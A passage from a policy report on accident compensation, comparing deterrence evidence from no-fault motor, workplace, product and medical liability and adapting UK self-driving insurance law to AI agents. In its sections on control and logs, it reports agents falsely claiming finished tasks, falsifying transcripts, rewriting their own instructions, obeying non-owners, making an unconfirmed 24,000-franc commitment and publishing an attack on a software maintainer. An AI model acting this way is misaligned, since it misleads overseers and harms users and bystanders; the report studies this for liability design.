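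The direction of the result therefore depends entirely on the adjustments, and its size depends on how researchers measure no-fault. *Three Essays on Insurance* (Ghazal, 2008), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, reports that the published version gave an increase of 13% to 14% when it compared states with and without no-fault, but about 7% when it used the share of claims that each law barred.

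*The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared the change in accidents in states that adopted no-fault between 1971 and 1976 with the change elsewhere. According to Ghazal, it found no significant relationship between no-fault and either accident rates or how carefully people drove.

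Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, identified a problem with all the earlier American work. Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory when they limited lawsuits, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of the two changes. Using data from 1970 to 1998, they compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed lawsuits. They estimated that limiting lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if applied to the whole country. When they looked only at the four years around each law's adoption, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which is plausible, but a longer comparison also gives other differences between states more time to build up and affect the estimate.

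Cohen and Dehejia also estimated the effect of insurance itself. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%, and they calculate that each percentage-point reduction raised deaths by about 2%. This would imply roughly 5% more deaths in a state that made insurance compulsory. Yet when they compared deaths directly, they found no clear rise after such laws. They attribute this to more careful driving by people who stayed uninsured, because they were now breaking the law. They may be right, but the 2% figure looks too high to rely on. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found that deaths were higher where the law required drivers to carry more cover, which gives some support to the idea that insurance increases deaths.

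### Why the American estimates differ

No-fault laws varied widely in how many lawsuits they prevented. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, found that even modest thresholds for suing halved the number of people who won compensation from the other driver. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the laws barred about 70% of accident victims from suing on average, but 79% in Hawaii and only 48% in Massachusetts. A study that treats every no-fault state alike therefore averages strong laws with weak ones. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* reports that litigation patterns in no-fault and lawsuit states also grew more alike over time, so adding later years of data does not necessarily improve such a study.

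Some of the larger estimates are hard to believe given the others. Ghazal cites a 1994 study by Frank Sloan and colleagues, which implied that barring a quarter of claims would raise the fatality rate of drivers over 21 by 18%. If that were right, laws that bar 70% of claims should have had an enormous effect, but nobody has found one.

It is also not obvious why no-fault should affect deaths, since a death will normally pass any threshold for suing and the family can still sue. The law could cause more deaths only by making people drive less carefully in general. Insured drivers would not have paid the damages personally even without no-fault, but careless ones risked higher premiums. Under no-fault, each insurer generally pays for its own customers' injuries, so a driver who causes a crash imposes much of the cost on other people's insurers, which cannot charge that driver more. Landes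 found that no-fault did less damage where a few insurers dominated the market, and suggested that they could more easily cooperate to make careless drivers pay. Cummins and colleagues recommended keeping no-fault but charging drivers with bad records much higher premiums.

No-fault probably made American roads slightly more dangerous, by a few per cent, but it may have had no effect. Premiums also deserve at least as much attention as lawsuits. This is encouraging for insurer-first regimes, which preserve the insurer's claim against whoever caused the accident, a claim that American no-fault largely gave up.

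### Quebec after 1978

In 1978 Quebec went further than any American state by abolishing lawsuits over all road injuries, however serious, and having a public insurer compensate everyone injured. The economists Rose Anne Devlin and Marc Gaudry published separate estimates of the effect on accidents in 1992. Ghazal reports both and adds estimates based on about thirty years of data from seven provinces.

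| Study | Comparison | Fatal accidents | Injury accidents | Accidents with only property damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin | Quebec and Ontario, 1966–84 | +9.6% | +26.7% | +5.3% |
| Gaudry | Quebec over time | +7% | +24% | +9% |
| Ghazal | Quebec and Manitoba against provinces that kept lawsuits | +6.3% | Higher | Higher |

The increase in injuries is large, but it may partly reflect better reporting. Once everyone with a minor injury, such as a sore neck, could claim from the public insurer, more people had a reason to report one. Deaths are a more reliable measure, and the three estimates for deaths are fairly close together.

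Quebec made two other changes in 1978, so its results do not isolate the effect of losing lawsuits. It made insurance compulsory, which brought in drivers who had been uninsured. The public insurer also charged a flat premium for injury cover, so a 19-year-old with three crashes paid the same as a careful driver of 50. Flat premiums made driving cheaper for the most dangerous people and removed the financial penalty for a bad record. Any of the three changes could account for a 7% increase in fatal accidents.

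Manitoba already had compulsory public insurance when it abolished injury lawsuits in 1994, so the ban was the main change. Its accident rates could in principle help separate the effect of the ban from that of the insurance, but the 6.3% estimate covers Quebec and Manitoba together. Ghazal's other results suggest that the strength of the ban matters. Fatal accidents rose by about 4% in Saskatchewan, which still allowed some lawsuits, and did not change significantly in Ontario, where seriously injured people could sue.

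Quebec's next reform provides better evidence on premiums because it changed only the price of bad driving. In 1992 the public insurer started charging more to drivers with demerit points for traffic offences, while lawsuits remained banned. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (2011), by Georges Dionne and colleagues, found that offences fell by about 15%. That figure doesn't measure accidents, but offences and accidents are closely related. A compensation scheme can evidently influence behaviour without lawsuits if it charges the people whose behaviour creates the risk.

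### New Zealand and Australia

Two studies of New Zealand reached opposite conclusions. In 1985 the legal scholar Craig Brown compared road accidents before and after the country abolished injury lawsuits in 1974, and found no sign that people drove worse afterward. In 1989 the economist Ian McEwin compared New Zealand with Australia from 1970 to 1981. According to Ghazal, McEwin found that the switch to no-fault raised fatal accidents per person by 16%.

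Both could fit the same facts. In December 1973, four months before the scheme began, New Zealand responded to the oil crisis by cutting its open-road speed limit to 50 miles per hour. Petrol was also expensive, so people had reason to drive less. Road deaths would have fallen with or without the scheme, and the trend alone cannot show whether they would have fallen further without it.

McEwin's comparison deals with this better, because Australians faced the oil crisis too. But it depends on Australia being a good guide to how New Zealand would have fared with lawsuits. Victoria, for example, introduced random breath tests in 1976 and New Zealand did not, which would make New Zealand's record look worse for reasons unrelated to compensation. Because so few places abolished lawsuits, one or two such differences can produce a large error. The 16% estimate is well above what most researchers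 have found in North America, and is more likely to be too high than too low.

Like Quebec, New Zealand charged vehicle owners a levy that did not depend on their driving record. Even if McEwin is right about the size of the increase, it may have come from abolishing lawsuits and putting nothing in their place.

### Employers and workplace deaths

Workers' compensation is a closer match to AI than motor insurance is, because the employer is a business that decides how safe the machinery is, and someone else is injured.

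The best-known estimates come from Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi, who published a series of studies around 1990. Benefits vary between American states, and higher benefits make claims more expensive, which raises premiums for employers with bad records. Moore and Viscusi found that workers were less likely to die on the job where benefits were higher. Their results imply that without workers' compensation, workplace deaths in the United States would have been roughly a fifth to a third more common. That effect is much larger than any credibly found for drivers, and it is in the opposite direction, with a no-fault scheme making people safer.

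Moore and Viscusi estimated what would happen if employers paid nothing for injuries, not how workers' compensation compared with the lawsuits it replaced. Researchers have studied that comparison using data from the early twentieth century, when states adopted workers' compensation one by one. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after states made the change, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose.

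Fishback's explanation is that coal miners then worked largely unsupervised, in separate chambers underground, and were paid by the ton. The mine's owner could do little about how carefully a miner propped up the roof, and guaranteed compensation gave the miner slightly less reason to stop digging and secure it. A factory owner, by contrast, could put a guard on a machine. If that is right, making a company pay for every accident reduces accidents when the company controls the danger, but can increase them when the victim controls it.

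The main objection to experience rating is that employers may hide injuries instead of preventing them. A manager might discourage staff from claiming, contest every claim, or move an injured worker to a desk job so that they lose no wages. John Ruser found in 1985 that when benefits rose, the number of reported injuries increased less at large employers than at small ones. Large employers' premiums depend more on their own records, so they may have worked harder either at safety or at resisting claims, and the finding is equally consistent with both.

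Deaths are hard to hide, so the objection does little to weaken Moore and Viscusi's main result. It would be a serious problem for a scheme covering losses like those in Case B. If an agent corrupts a customer's records, the developer may be the first to know and the only one able to prove it, and a premium that rises with every reported failure gives the developer a reason not to report it.

### Manufacturers

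Very little research measures whether liability makes products safer, because manufacturers sell the same products across states. If Ohio makes it easier to sue carmakers and they respond by building safer cars, they will sell those cars in Texas too, so comparing the two states won't show the effect. Studies of liability for AI developers will have the same problem, since developers sell much the same model everywhere.

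In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine, and found no good evidence that liability had made any of them safer. They argue that regulators and the fear of losing customers already push the makers of widely sold products towards safety, while lawsuits are very expensive. Two legal scholars, John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, disputed the article. Polinsky and Shavell replied in the Harvard Law Review that they had been misrepresented. They said they had not claimed that product liability has no effect on the safety of such products, and that whether it is worth having depends on the product.

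That narrower position is reasonable. Their case is weaker for a new product that regulators do not yet understand and whose victims are often not its customers.

Small aircraft provide one of the few real experiments. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed individual aircraft and found that they became less likely to crash once they passed the age limit. Owners and pilots probably took more care because they could no longer expect to recover money from the manufacturer. This is good evidence that compensation can make product users less careful. It is much weaker evidence about manufacturers, because the planes in the study were already built and could not be redesigned.

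Another study credited limits on lawsuits with reducing accidental deaths across American states, on the theory that such limits make safer products and services cheaper and more widely available. Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths Relies on Junk Science* points out that the study did not distinguish deaths caused by products from other deaths, and left out road accidents. The study also relied heavily on changes in the first year after each law, before new rules could plausibly have affected what people bought. Public Citizen campaigns against limits on lawsuits, but these criticisms are sound.

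The effect of the American vaccine scheme on safety is hard to measure, because the 1986 law applied to every American manufacturer at once and left no group to compare them with. It would otherwise be an ideal test, since Congress largely removed manufacturers' liability for design and the tax that replaced it doesn't vary with side effects. The later record is not alarming. Most of the lawsuits before 1986 had concerned the old whooping cough vaccine, and during the 1990s American manufacturers replaced it with a version that had fewer side effects, despite little threat of being sued. But they may have had other reasons to switch, since Japan had been using such vaccines since 1981, American health officials wanted them, and government programmes buy a large share of childhood vaccines. An AI developer with a demanding regulator and one dominant, well-informed customer might also keep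 improving its product, but few are in that position.

### Doctors and hospitals

Medicine has produced better experiments than manufacturing, with conflicting results. American service members on active duty cannot sue over bad treatment in a military hospital, but the military supports those left disabled. Their families can sue. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared the two groups. Hospitals spent about 5% less on the patients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse on any outcome the study measured. The right to sue seems to have led to extra tests without improving patients' health.

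In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied hospitals in five states that limited malpractice damages in the early 2000s. They found that avoidable complications became more common there than in similar states without new limits.

The two studies may have found different results because individual doctors responded in one and hospitals in the other. In the military study, a doctor treats both kinds of patient on the same ward, with the same equipment and infection checks. The doctor can order fewer scans for a patient who cannot sue, but the hospital cannot run a separate safety programme for each group. A state-wide limit on damages affects the hospital's whole budget, including what it spends on training and supervision. AI developers also make most of their safety decisions for all their customers at once, so the state-wide study is probably the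 better guide to how they would respond.

### From drivers to developers

*Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (Schwartz, 1994) helps to explain why the results differ so much between groups. Several legal scholars had argued that the threat of liability hardly changes behaviour, because people already have other reasons to be careful, insurance pays the damages, and many accidents result from a moment's inattention. Schwartz replies that each point is strong in some settings and weak in others. He concludes that liability does deter, though considerably less than economic models predict.

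The objections are strongest for drivers. A driver who speeds may die in a crash, and has that to fear whatever the law says about compensation. Drivers also often cause accidents by looking away from the road, which no legal rule can entirely prevent. If removing some of their liability still increased deaths by a few per cent, the effect could be much larger for people whose carelessness doesn't endanger themselves.

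Schwartz notes that a defective product endangers its users, not the company that made it. Large companies should also be able to estimate their potential liability reasonably well. Many carry no liability insurance, and others have policies with large deductibles or premiums that depend on their claims. Even their careless mistakes are easier to prevent, because a manufacturer can check for errors on the assembly line. All this is true of a large AI developer. Nobody at the company gets hurt when its agent injures a warehouse visitor, and the company can test the agent thousands of times before selling it.

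However, unlike a driver, a developer has a reputation to protect. Schwartz thinks reputational pressure usually matters only once the media have drawn attention to a particular danger, and that lawsuits help draw that attention.

Schwartz also advises economists to spend less effort on fine-tuning liability rules, because the rules affect behaviour so imprecisely. This advice applies to k, the share of the harm that a developer pays for. The difference between a k of 0.30 and one of 0.35 will probably never affect anyone's decisions. The large effects in these studies come from bigger differences, such as Quebec's decision to start charging bad drivers more, or the difference between employers who pay for injuries and those who do not.

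None of this research can show whether a scheme changes the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a compensation scheme made developers less careful, and the chance of a catastrophic failure rose from 1% a year to 1.5%. Over twenty years, the expected number of catastrophes would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Most likely none would happen with or without the scheme, and researchers comparing the two would then report that it had no effect.

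## Applying the vehicle model to AI agents

Britain's insurer-first regime relies on nearly every car having a number plate, a registered keeper and a manufacturer that a court can identify, and on crashes happening in a particular place. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, nevertheless uses the vehicle legislation as a model for AI agents. It suggests that insurers compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Some parts of the vehicle scheme would transfer to agents much more easily than others.

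| Part of the vehicle scheme | Nearest counterpart for AI agents | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Official list of covered vehicles | A register of approved agents | Could be built for agents with a fixed job |
| "Driving itself" test | Levels of autonomy, or a test based on the agent's logs | Could be built, but hard to apply |
| Registered keeper who must insure | The deployer | Deployers exist, but the duty to insure is missing |
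| Accident at a known place and time | A logged action | Usually exists for robots, less often for software |
| Covered losses | Injury and property damage | Exists for physical harm, missing for most other harm |
| Recorded data | Activity logs | Exists, without common standards or a right of access |
| Fund for uninsured vehicles | None | Missing |
| Producer to recover from | The developer of the model or the agent | Exists for most commercial products, missing for some downloadable ones |

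### Registering agents and their deployers

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a single vehicle or a whole type. The authorisation must specify how each self-driving feature switches on and off, and where and in what circumstances it can drive safely. A regulator could authorise an agent with a fixed job in a similar way. It could test the agent in Case A on one kind of warehouse equipment and approve it for that use only.

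An agent that does general office work is harder to approve. Its behaviour depends on the model, the software around the model, and the tools and permissions its deployer chooses, and any of these can change the day after approval. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents could install programs and rewrite the files containing their own operating instructions, so approval of the original version would have meant little once they had made such changes.

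Estonia's government is planning a register of AI agents that would resemble a record of vehicle keepers more than a list of approved vehicles. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) explains that each agent would have a code linked to a person, so that the authorities could check on whose behalf it was acting. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (2026), the economy minister, Vahtras, presented registration as a way to close an "accountability gap". The government has since narrowed the plan so that, at first, only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each. The deployers in Cases A and B are businesses, so neither could register at that stage. Experts warn that the register could create security risks.

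In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to put their users' interests first, as fiduciaries do (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). This resembles the British list more closely, because being listed would mark an agent as trusted. However, a duty to the user would not help the company in Case B, which was not using the agent that deleted its records. In June, China adopted a national standard that gives agents "digital ID cards" (Cao (2026), *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The American government does not yet have a single identity system for agents, even across its own agencies (PYMNTS (2026), *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*).

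An AI agent's identifier would help an injured person mainly in the way a number plate does, by leading them to the deployer and then to the deployer's insurer. Number plates work partly because the police can see when a car has none, whereas a website may be unable to tell an unidentified agent from a human visitor. Companies could still refuse unidentified agents high-stakes permissions, such as deleting anything from a customer database.

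One policy could cover everything a deployer's agents do, much as a fleet policy covers a taxi company's cars. Insuring each agent separately would make little sense, since a business can start a thousand of them and shut them down within hours. The law would have to make the deployer's policy compulsory, assuming insurers were willing to sell it.

### Who was in control

Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* applies only if the vehicle was driving itself. For AI agents, Interface proposes five levels of autonomy in place of that test. Agents at levels 1 and 2 perform narrow tasks under close supervision, and users remain largely liable for the agents' actions. A level 5 agent decides what to do and does it with minimal human involvement, so more of the liability moves to developers. Interface hopes this would encourage developers to build in approval steps, because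 an agent that asks before spending money would be classed at a lower level and expose them to less legal risk.

The brief is less clear about the middle of the scale. In one passage, responsibility starts to move to developers at level 3, but in another, users remain in charge up to and including level 3. An insurer needs a yes-or-no test, which the single threshold in the 2018 Act provides. Interface also accepts that nobody has a good way to measure an agent's level, because the level depends on the agent's tools and supervision as well as on the model.

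Even a perfect measure would describe only the product, but who is in control can change several times within one task. For cars, the 2024 Act relies on the user-in-charge, who is in a position to take control (*Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use* (2024)). A car that needs this person to take over must give a warning they can notice, allow them enough time to respond, and keep driving safely in the meantime.

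AI agents do not hand over control as clearly as automated vehicles do. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, humans started most of the agents' actions, but the software also prompted the agents every 30 minutes to check for work. The researchers judged that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and return it to a person, though newer models may be better at this. Some of the agents also followed instructions from people who were not their owners. Cars do not have this problem, because a bystander cannot redirect a car by talking to it.

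*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case in which the user and the agent each controlled part of the task. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers that he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend.

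Yao would have courts examine the harmful step itself, using four questions that the agent's log should answer:

- Did a human set an overall objective?
- Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as making a legal commitment, without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to a human objective, but nobody confirmed the payment. Yao concludes that whoever built or supplied the agent may be liable for not limiting what it could spend. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay.

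These questions are more useful than levels of autonomy, but a victim should not have to answer them before being paid. Suppose an employee in Case B told the agent to clear out old files, the agent chose 4,000 of them, and the employee clicked "approve" without reading the list. Lawyers could argue for months over who deleted the records. The deployer's policy could avoid that argument by covering harm done through the deployer's agents whether or not a human approved the step. After paying the victim, the insurer would use Yao's questions to decide whether to pursue the developer. But the insurer would also pay for some plainly human mistakes without proof of fault, and premiums would have to reflect that.

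The insurer would have some legal support for a claim against the developer. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. This exception matters for agents because they are useful partly for finding methods that nobody specified.

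Moving responsibility away from deployers creates moral hazard. Kolt quotes a warning that operators could escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Interface raises the same concern, noting that officials approve a self-driving car before anyone uses it, whereas a deployer must judge for itself whether an agent is safe. One possible solution is to follow the 2018 Act, which lets insurers reclaim money from policyholders who neglect critical updates. Once the victim has been paid in full, a statute for agents could similarly let the insurer reclaim money from a deployer that gave an agent an obviously unsuitable job.

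### Financial harm, lost data and damaged reputations

The 2018 Act covers death, injury and property damage, but much of the harm that agents do is of other kinds. Heyneman's loss was financial. Yao also describes a software maintainer who rejected a coding agent's contribution in February 2026 and then found that the agent had published a personal attack on him. Its operator had let it write and publish blog posts without review. A copy of the vehicle statute would not compensate the maintainer, because the harm was to his reputation.

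Parliament could add financial loss to the list, but that would be a bigger change than the one it made for cars. The 2018 Act spares victims from proving fault, mostly for kinds of harm the law already compensated. Even a careless person usually owes a stranger nothing for pure economic loss. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that negligence law normally requires a special relationship, in which one side has assumed responsibility to the other. The company in Case B may never have heard of the developer or the deployer.

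The same rule would block the insurer's recovery claim. Under section 5, other people owe the insurer only what they owed the victim. If Parliament made the insurer pay the company its £100,000, and the developer owed the company nothing, the insurer could recover nothing from the developer. The company would be much better off, but k, the share of the harm the developer pays for, would still be zero. Any extension to financial loss therefore has to increase the developer's liability as well as the insurer's.

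A narrower extension would cover the cost of restoring or recreating lost data, up to a limit. That cost is easier to measure than lost business and harder to exaggerate. Reputational harm is probably best left to defamation law, since a court has to decide whether the statement was false before anyone can work out what the victim is owed.

The idea of an accident also needs adapting. A deployer in Leeds might run an agent on a server in Ireland that deletes the records of a company in Cardiff. The statute could apply wherever the victim suffers the loss, so that the Cardiff company could claim at home. It is harder to decide what counts as one accident. The 2018 Act caps property damage for "any one accident" and treats causally related accidents as one. That is reasonable for a motorway pile-up, but if one flaw led a deployer's agent to corrupt the records of 500 customers, its insurer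 could argue that they must share a single cap. The £1.2 million cap for vehicles would average £2,400 per customer.

### Logs as evidence

Agents can produce better records than cars can. Kolt notes that developers can design agents to document their activities automatically, and Yao wants logs to include every instruction, action, approval and change to the system, with the time of each. An insurer could then see what the human asked for and what the agent did.

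An agent's own account is not enough to establish what it did. Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting that they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. Kolt points out that the written reasoning many agents produce may not reflect how they reached a decision. A reliable log therefore has to come from software that the agent cannot alter, and should record what happened to the files as well as what the agent reported.

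Yao sees a conflict of interest in the developer or deployer controlling the log when it is also the likely defendant. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or incomplete, or require it to prove that it was not responsible. The taskforce's draft statement likewise suggests that courts could make assumptions to fill gaps in the evidence. Yao's remedy seems fair when the company chose not to keep records, but it is harsher on a small deployer that never had access to its model provider's records.

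The evidence will often be split between several parties. The model provider may have the model's outputs, the deployer may have the list of actions, and the victim may have the server records that show the damage. A shared identifier would help an insurer match these records. A statute for agents could give the government the same power it has under the 2024 Act to make companies share data with insurers. The power would need tighter limits for agents, because an office agent's log may contain other people's emails and trade secrets.

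Good logs would settle most arguments about what happened in Case B. The insurer would still need the developer's test results to prove that the developer should have added a check on mass deletions, just as it would need a carmaker's test results in a similar claim about a car.

### When nobody can repay the insurer

The 2024 Act requires the company responsible for an authorised vehicle to be of "good financial standing". Most AI agents have no such company responsible for them. SCL reports that contracts will usually divide the risk among the businesses in the supply chain. The victim is not a party to those contracts, and section 5 would give the insurer only the victim's rights.

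The company with the most money may be the hardest for an insurer to recover from. Under the taskforce's final statement, developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of them, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The insurer might have a better claim against the small firm that turned the model into a bookkeeping agent, but that firm could be unable to pay. Interface would often hold everyone on the developer's side jointly responsible. Victims and insurers would then not have to work out which company made the mistake, but a model developer could end up paying for the errors of a firm it had never dealt with. It would be more predictable to require one solvent company to answer for each registered agent, as the 2024 Act does for vehicles.

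That requirement would not work for an agent that someone assembles from free parts. Shapira and colleagues built their agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to email, files and other tools. Two of the six named agents ran on Claude, which Anthropic sells, but the other four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If a British business combined OpenClaw with a downloaded model and the result deleted a stranger's records, the business's insurer could try to sue an overseas developer that had received no payment and did not know the business existed. The developer could also argue that the business had modified the model.

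In such a case the law could treat the deployer as the developer, since it chose and assembled the parts. The insurer could then recover only from its own customer, and the premium would be its only way to influence how careful that customer is. It could charge more to insure agents with no solvent developer behind them. This would make free models more expensive to use, which their supporters would dislike, but the higher price would reflect a cost that strangers now bear.

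Some deployers would not insure, and victims would be unable to trace others. Agents have no equivalent of the Motor Insurers' Bureau, and no established group of insurers to fund one. Fraud would also be a serious problem. A company whose own staff had deleted its records could blame an unknown agent, and a compensation fund might struggle to disprove the claim. A hit-and-run, by contrast, leaves a physical injury such as a broken leg. A fund limited to physical injury would therefore be much safer to set up.

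### Cases A and B under an adapted statute

Suppose Parliament copied the 2018 Act but replaced the list of vehicles with a list of approved agents, required deployers to buy insurance, and covered accidents on private premises. Without the last change, the visitor in Case A would have no claim even if a listed driverless vehicle had hit them, because the present Act applies only on roads and in other public places.

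In Case A the visitor knows which warehouse they were in, so they can find the deployer and its insurer. The log shows that the agent was moving the machine at the time. The visitor proves that the movement at least partly caused the injury, and the insurer pays £100,000.

The insurer's recovery claim depends on how the warehouse company bought the agent. If the agent came built into the machine, the insurer can claim under the Consumer Protection Act by proving a defect. If the company subscribed to the agent online and connected it to an older machine, the Act probably does not cover the agent, and the insurer would have to prove that the developer was careless. In Case A, the insurer can therefore end up paying the visitor and recovering nothing from the developer.

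The claim in Case B is likely to stop much earlier. The company first has to discover whose agent deleted its records, and that agent may be neither listed nor insured. Even if the agent is listed and insured, the claim fails unless a court treats the records as property, because the loss is otherwise not an injury or property damage.

Now suppose the statute also covers restoring data, and £60,000 of the company's £100,000 loss is the cost of recreating its records. The insurer pays the £60,000, and the company bears the other £40,000 in lost sales. The insurer can recover the £60,000 from the developer only if the developer was liable to the company, which it probably was not. For the loss in Case B to fall ultimately on the developer, Parliament would have to make developers liable to strangers for lost data. The Law Commission's proposals on product liability might do part of this, depending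 on how they treat data belonging to businesses.

### Where the model fits best and worst

The vehicle model fits best where an agent controls a machine. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that deliver parcels, patrol public places and care for elderly people. A delivery robot that knocks someone over on a pavement is much like the driverless taxi. A known business operates the robot, its sensors have recorded the collision, the victim has a physical injury, and a manufacturer sold the robot with its software installed. Perlo and colleagues recommend compulsory testing and certification for such machines, which could supply the official list. They also warn that existing rules for robots do not suit machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, so a certificate would need renewing after major updates.

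Some purely digital services would also fit the vehicle model, provided they do a limited job for a company that can pay. If a licensed bank offered customers an agent that paid their bills, the regulator would know who the deployer was, and the bank could afford insurance. A payment to the wrong account has an exact amount, time and recipient, so Parliament could define that loss and make the bank's insurer refund it without extending the scheme to every kind of financial harm.

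The vehicle model is least suited to general-purpose agents that act across the internet on behalf of people nobody can identify. The agent that attacked the software maintainer is an example. Its operator later came forward, but a less scrupulous one could have stayed hidden, and the vehicle statute does not cover the kind of loss the agent caused.

The vehicle model would also not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents involved were in an internal OpenAI test, so they would not have been on a list of agents approved for use. A statute for agents would need a separate rule requiring developers to insure their tests.

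## Whether insurers can price the risk of AI agents

A law that requires every deployer to buy insurance achieves little if insurers refuse to sell it. If they charge careful and careless customers the same price, victims get paid, but the insurance gives nobody a reason to build or choose a safer agent. As of late 2026, insurers are willing to cover some agents, mostly for modest sums, and are still working out how to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

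### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers do best with many similar losses that happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a £100,000 loss like the one in Case B. It expects about 100 claims a year, costing £10 million in total, and the total will nearly always fall between £7 million and £13 million. It can charge each customer £1,000 plus expenses and be fairly sure of covering the claims. But it needs data to know that the chance is 1% and not 5%, and some limit on the size of the losses, because it must hold enough capital to pay them.

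The industry has a more detailed test, a list of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re published in 1982. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from an American think tank, describes how an insurance industry body, the Geneva Association, applied the test to generative AI. AI failed three criteria, raised concerns on five and passed one. The failures were the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what the customer and the insurer know about the risk. (Elsewhere the paper lists the frequency of losses instead of the average loss.)

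An insurer would price fraud, copyright and bad advice separately, just as it prices fire and theft separately. CSIS exaggerates the difficulty of pricing AI risk by grouping these losses together to show that AI has no stable average loss. Its examples range from the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, and include a $25 million fraud in which criminals used a deepfake to deceive the engineering firm Arup.

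A more serious problem is that insurers know little about the risk. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, respondents said they knew little about how their customers used AI and collected little data on it. And by the time an insurer has three years of claims for an agent, the developer may have replaced the underlying model several times. Case A is easier to price because insurers have long experience of what industrial injuries cost, even if they don't yet know how often agents cause them.

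### One flaw and thousands of claims

Correlated loss is the hardest problem. Suppose the 10,000 deployers all use the same model, and each year also brings a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every agent delete somebody's records. Claims in such a year would reach £1 billion. The expected annual cost per customer would rise from £1,000 to about £1,990, roughly doubling the premium, but the claims from one such year would equal about 50 years of premiums.

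Finding more customers does not solve this. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show that as an insurer adds customers, the variance of its average claim approaches:

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

Here q is the chance of a shared failure in a given year, S is the average claim per customer in such a year, and I is the average in other years. With the figures above, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about £9,850 per customer, nearly five times the expected cost. It is about the same whether the insurer has 100,000 customers or ten million, whereas it would shrink towards zero as the number of customers grew if the losses were independent.

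Real failures would be less uniform, because a flawed model does more damage where it can delete a database than where it can only read one, and some deployers would have backups. Insurers have also survived shared software failures. Trout puts insured losses at $3 billion for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and at between $400 million and $1.5 billion for the 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike. In 2017 cyber insurers still paid out only about a third of their premiums in claims. But they had excluded or capped many catastrophic losses, so their record is weak evidence that they could pay for much larger ones.

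An insurer could track which model each customer uses and stop selling cover when too many depend on the same one. That would protect the insurer, but under a compulsory scheme it could leave deployers of the most popular models unable to buy a policy.

### Exclusions and unclear policies

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from standard policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts template wording for American insurers, has written three optional AI exclusions. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, mostly these templates. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants, and reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

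The broadest wording comes from the insurer W.R. Berkley, which would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The warehouse company in Case A could lose its cover because the visitor's lawyer blamed an agent, even if the agent had nothing to do with the injury. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

Insurers that have permission to use an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, has permission but says it has no current plans to use the exclusion. The Geneva Association's review in October 2025 found that general and product liability policies still covered injuries and physical damage from faulty AI. The review compared 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and found that 90 of the 112 combinations were excluded. This count overstates the gap in cover, because a business needs only one policy to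 cover each risk, and some policies are not meant to cover some of the risks. Employment cover, for instance, is not meant to pay for a data breach.

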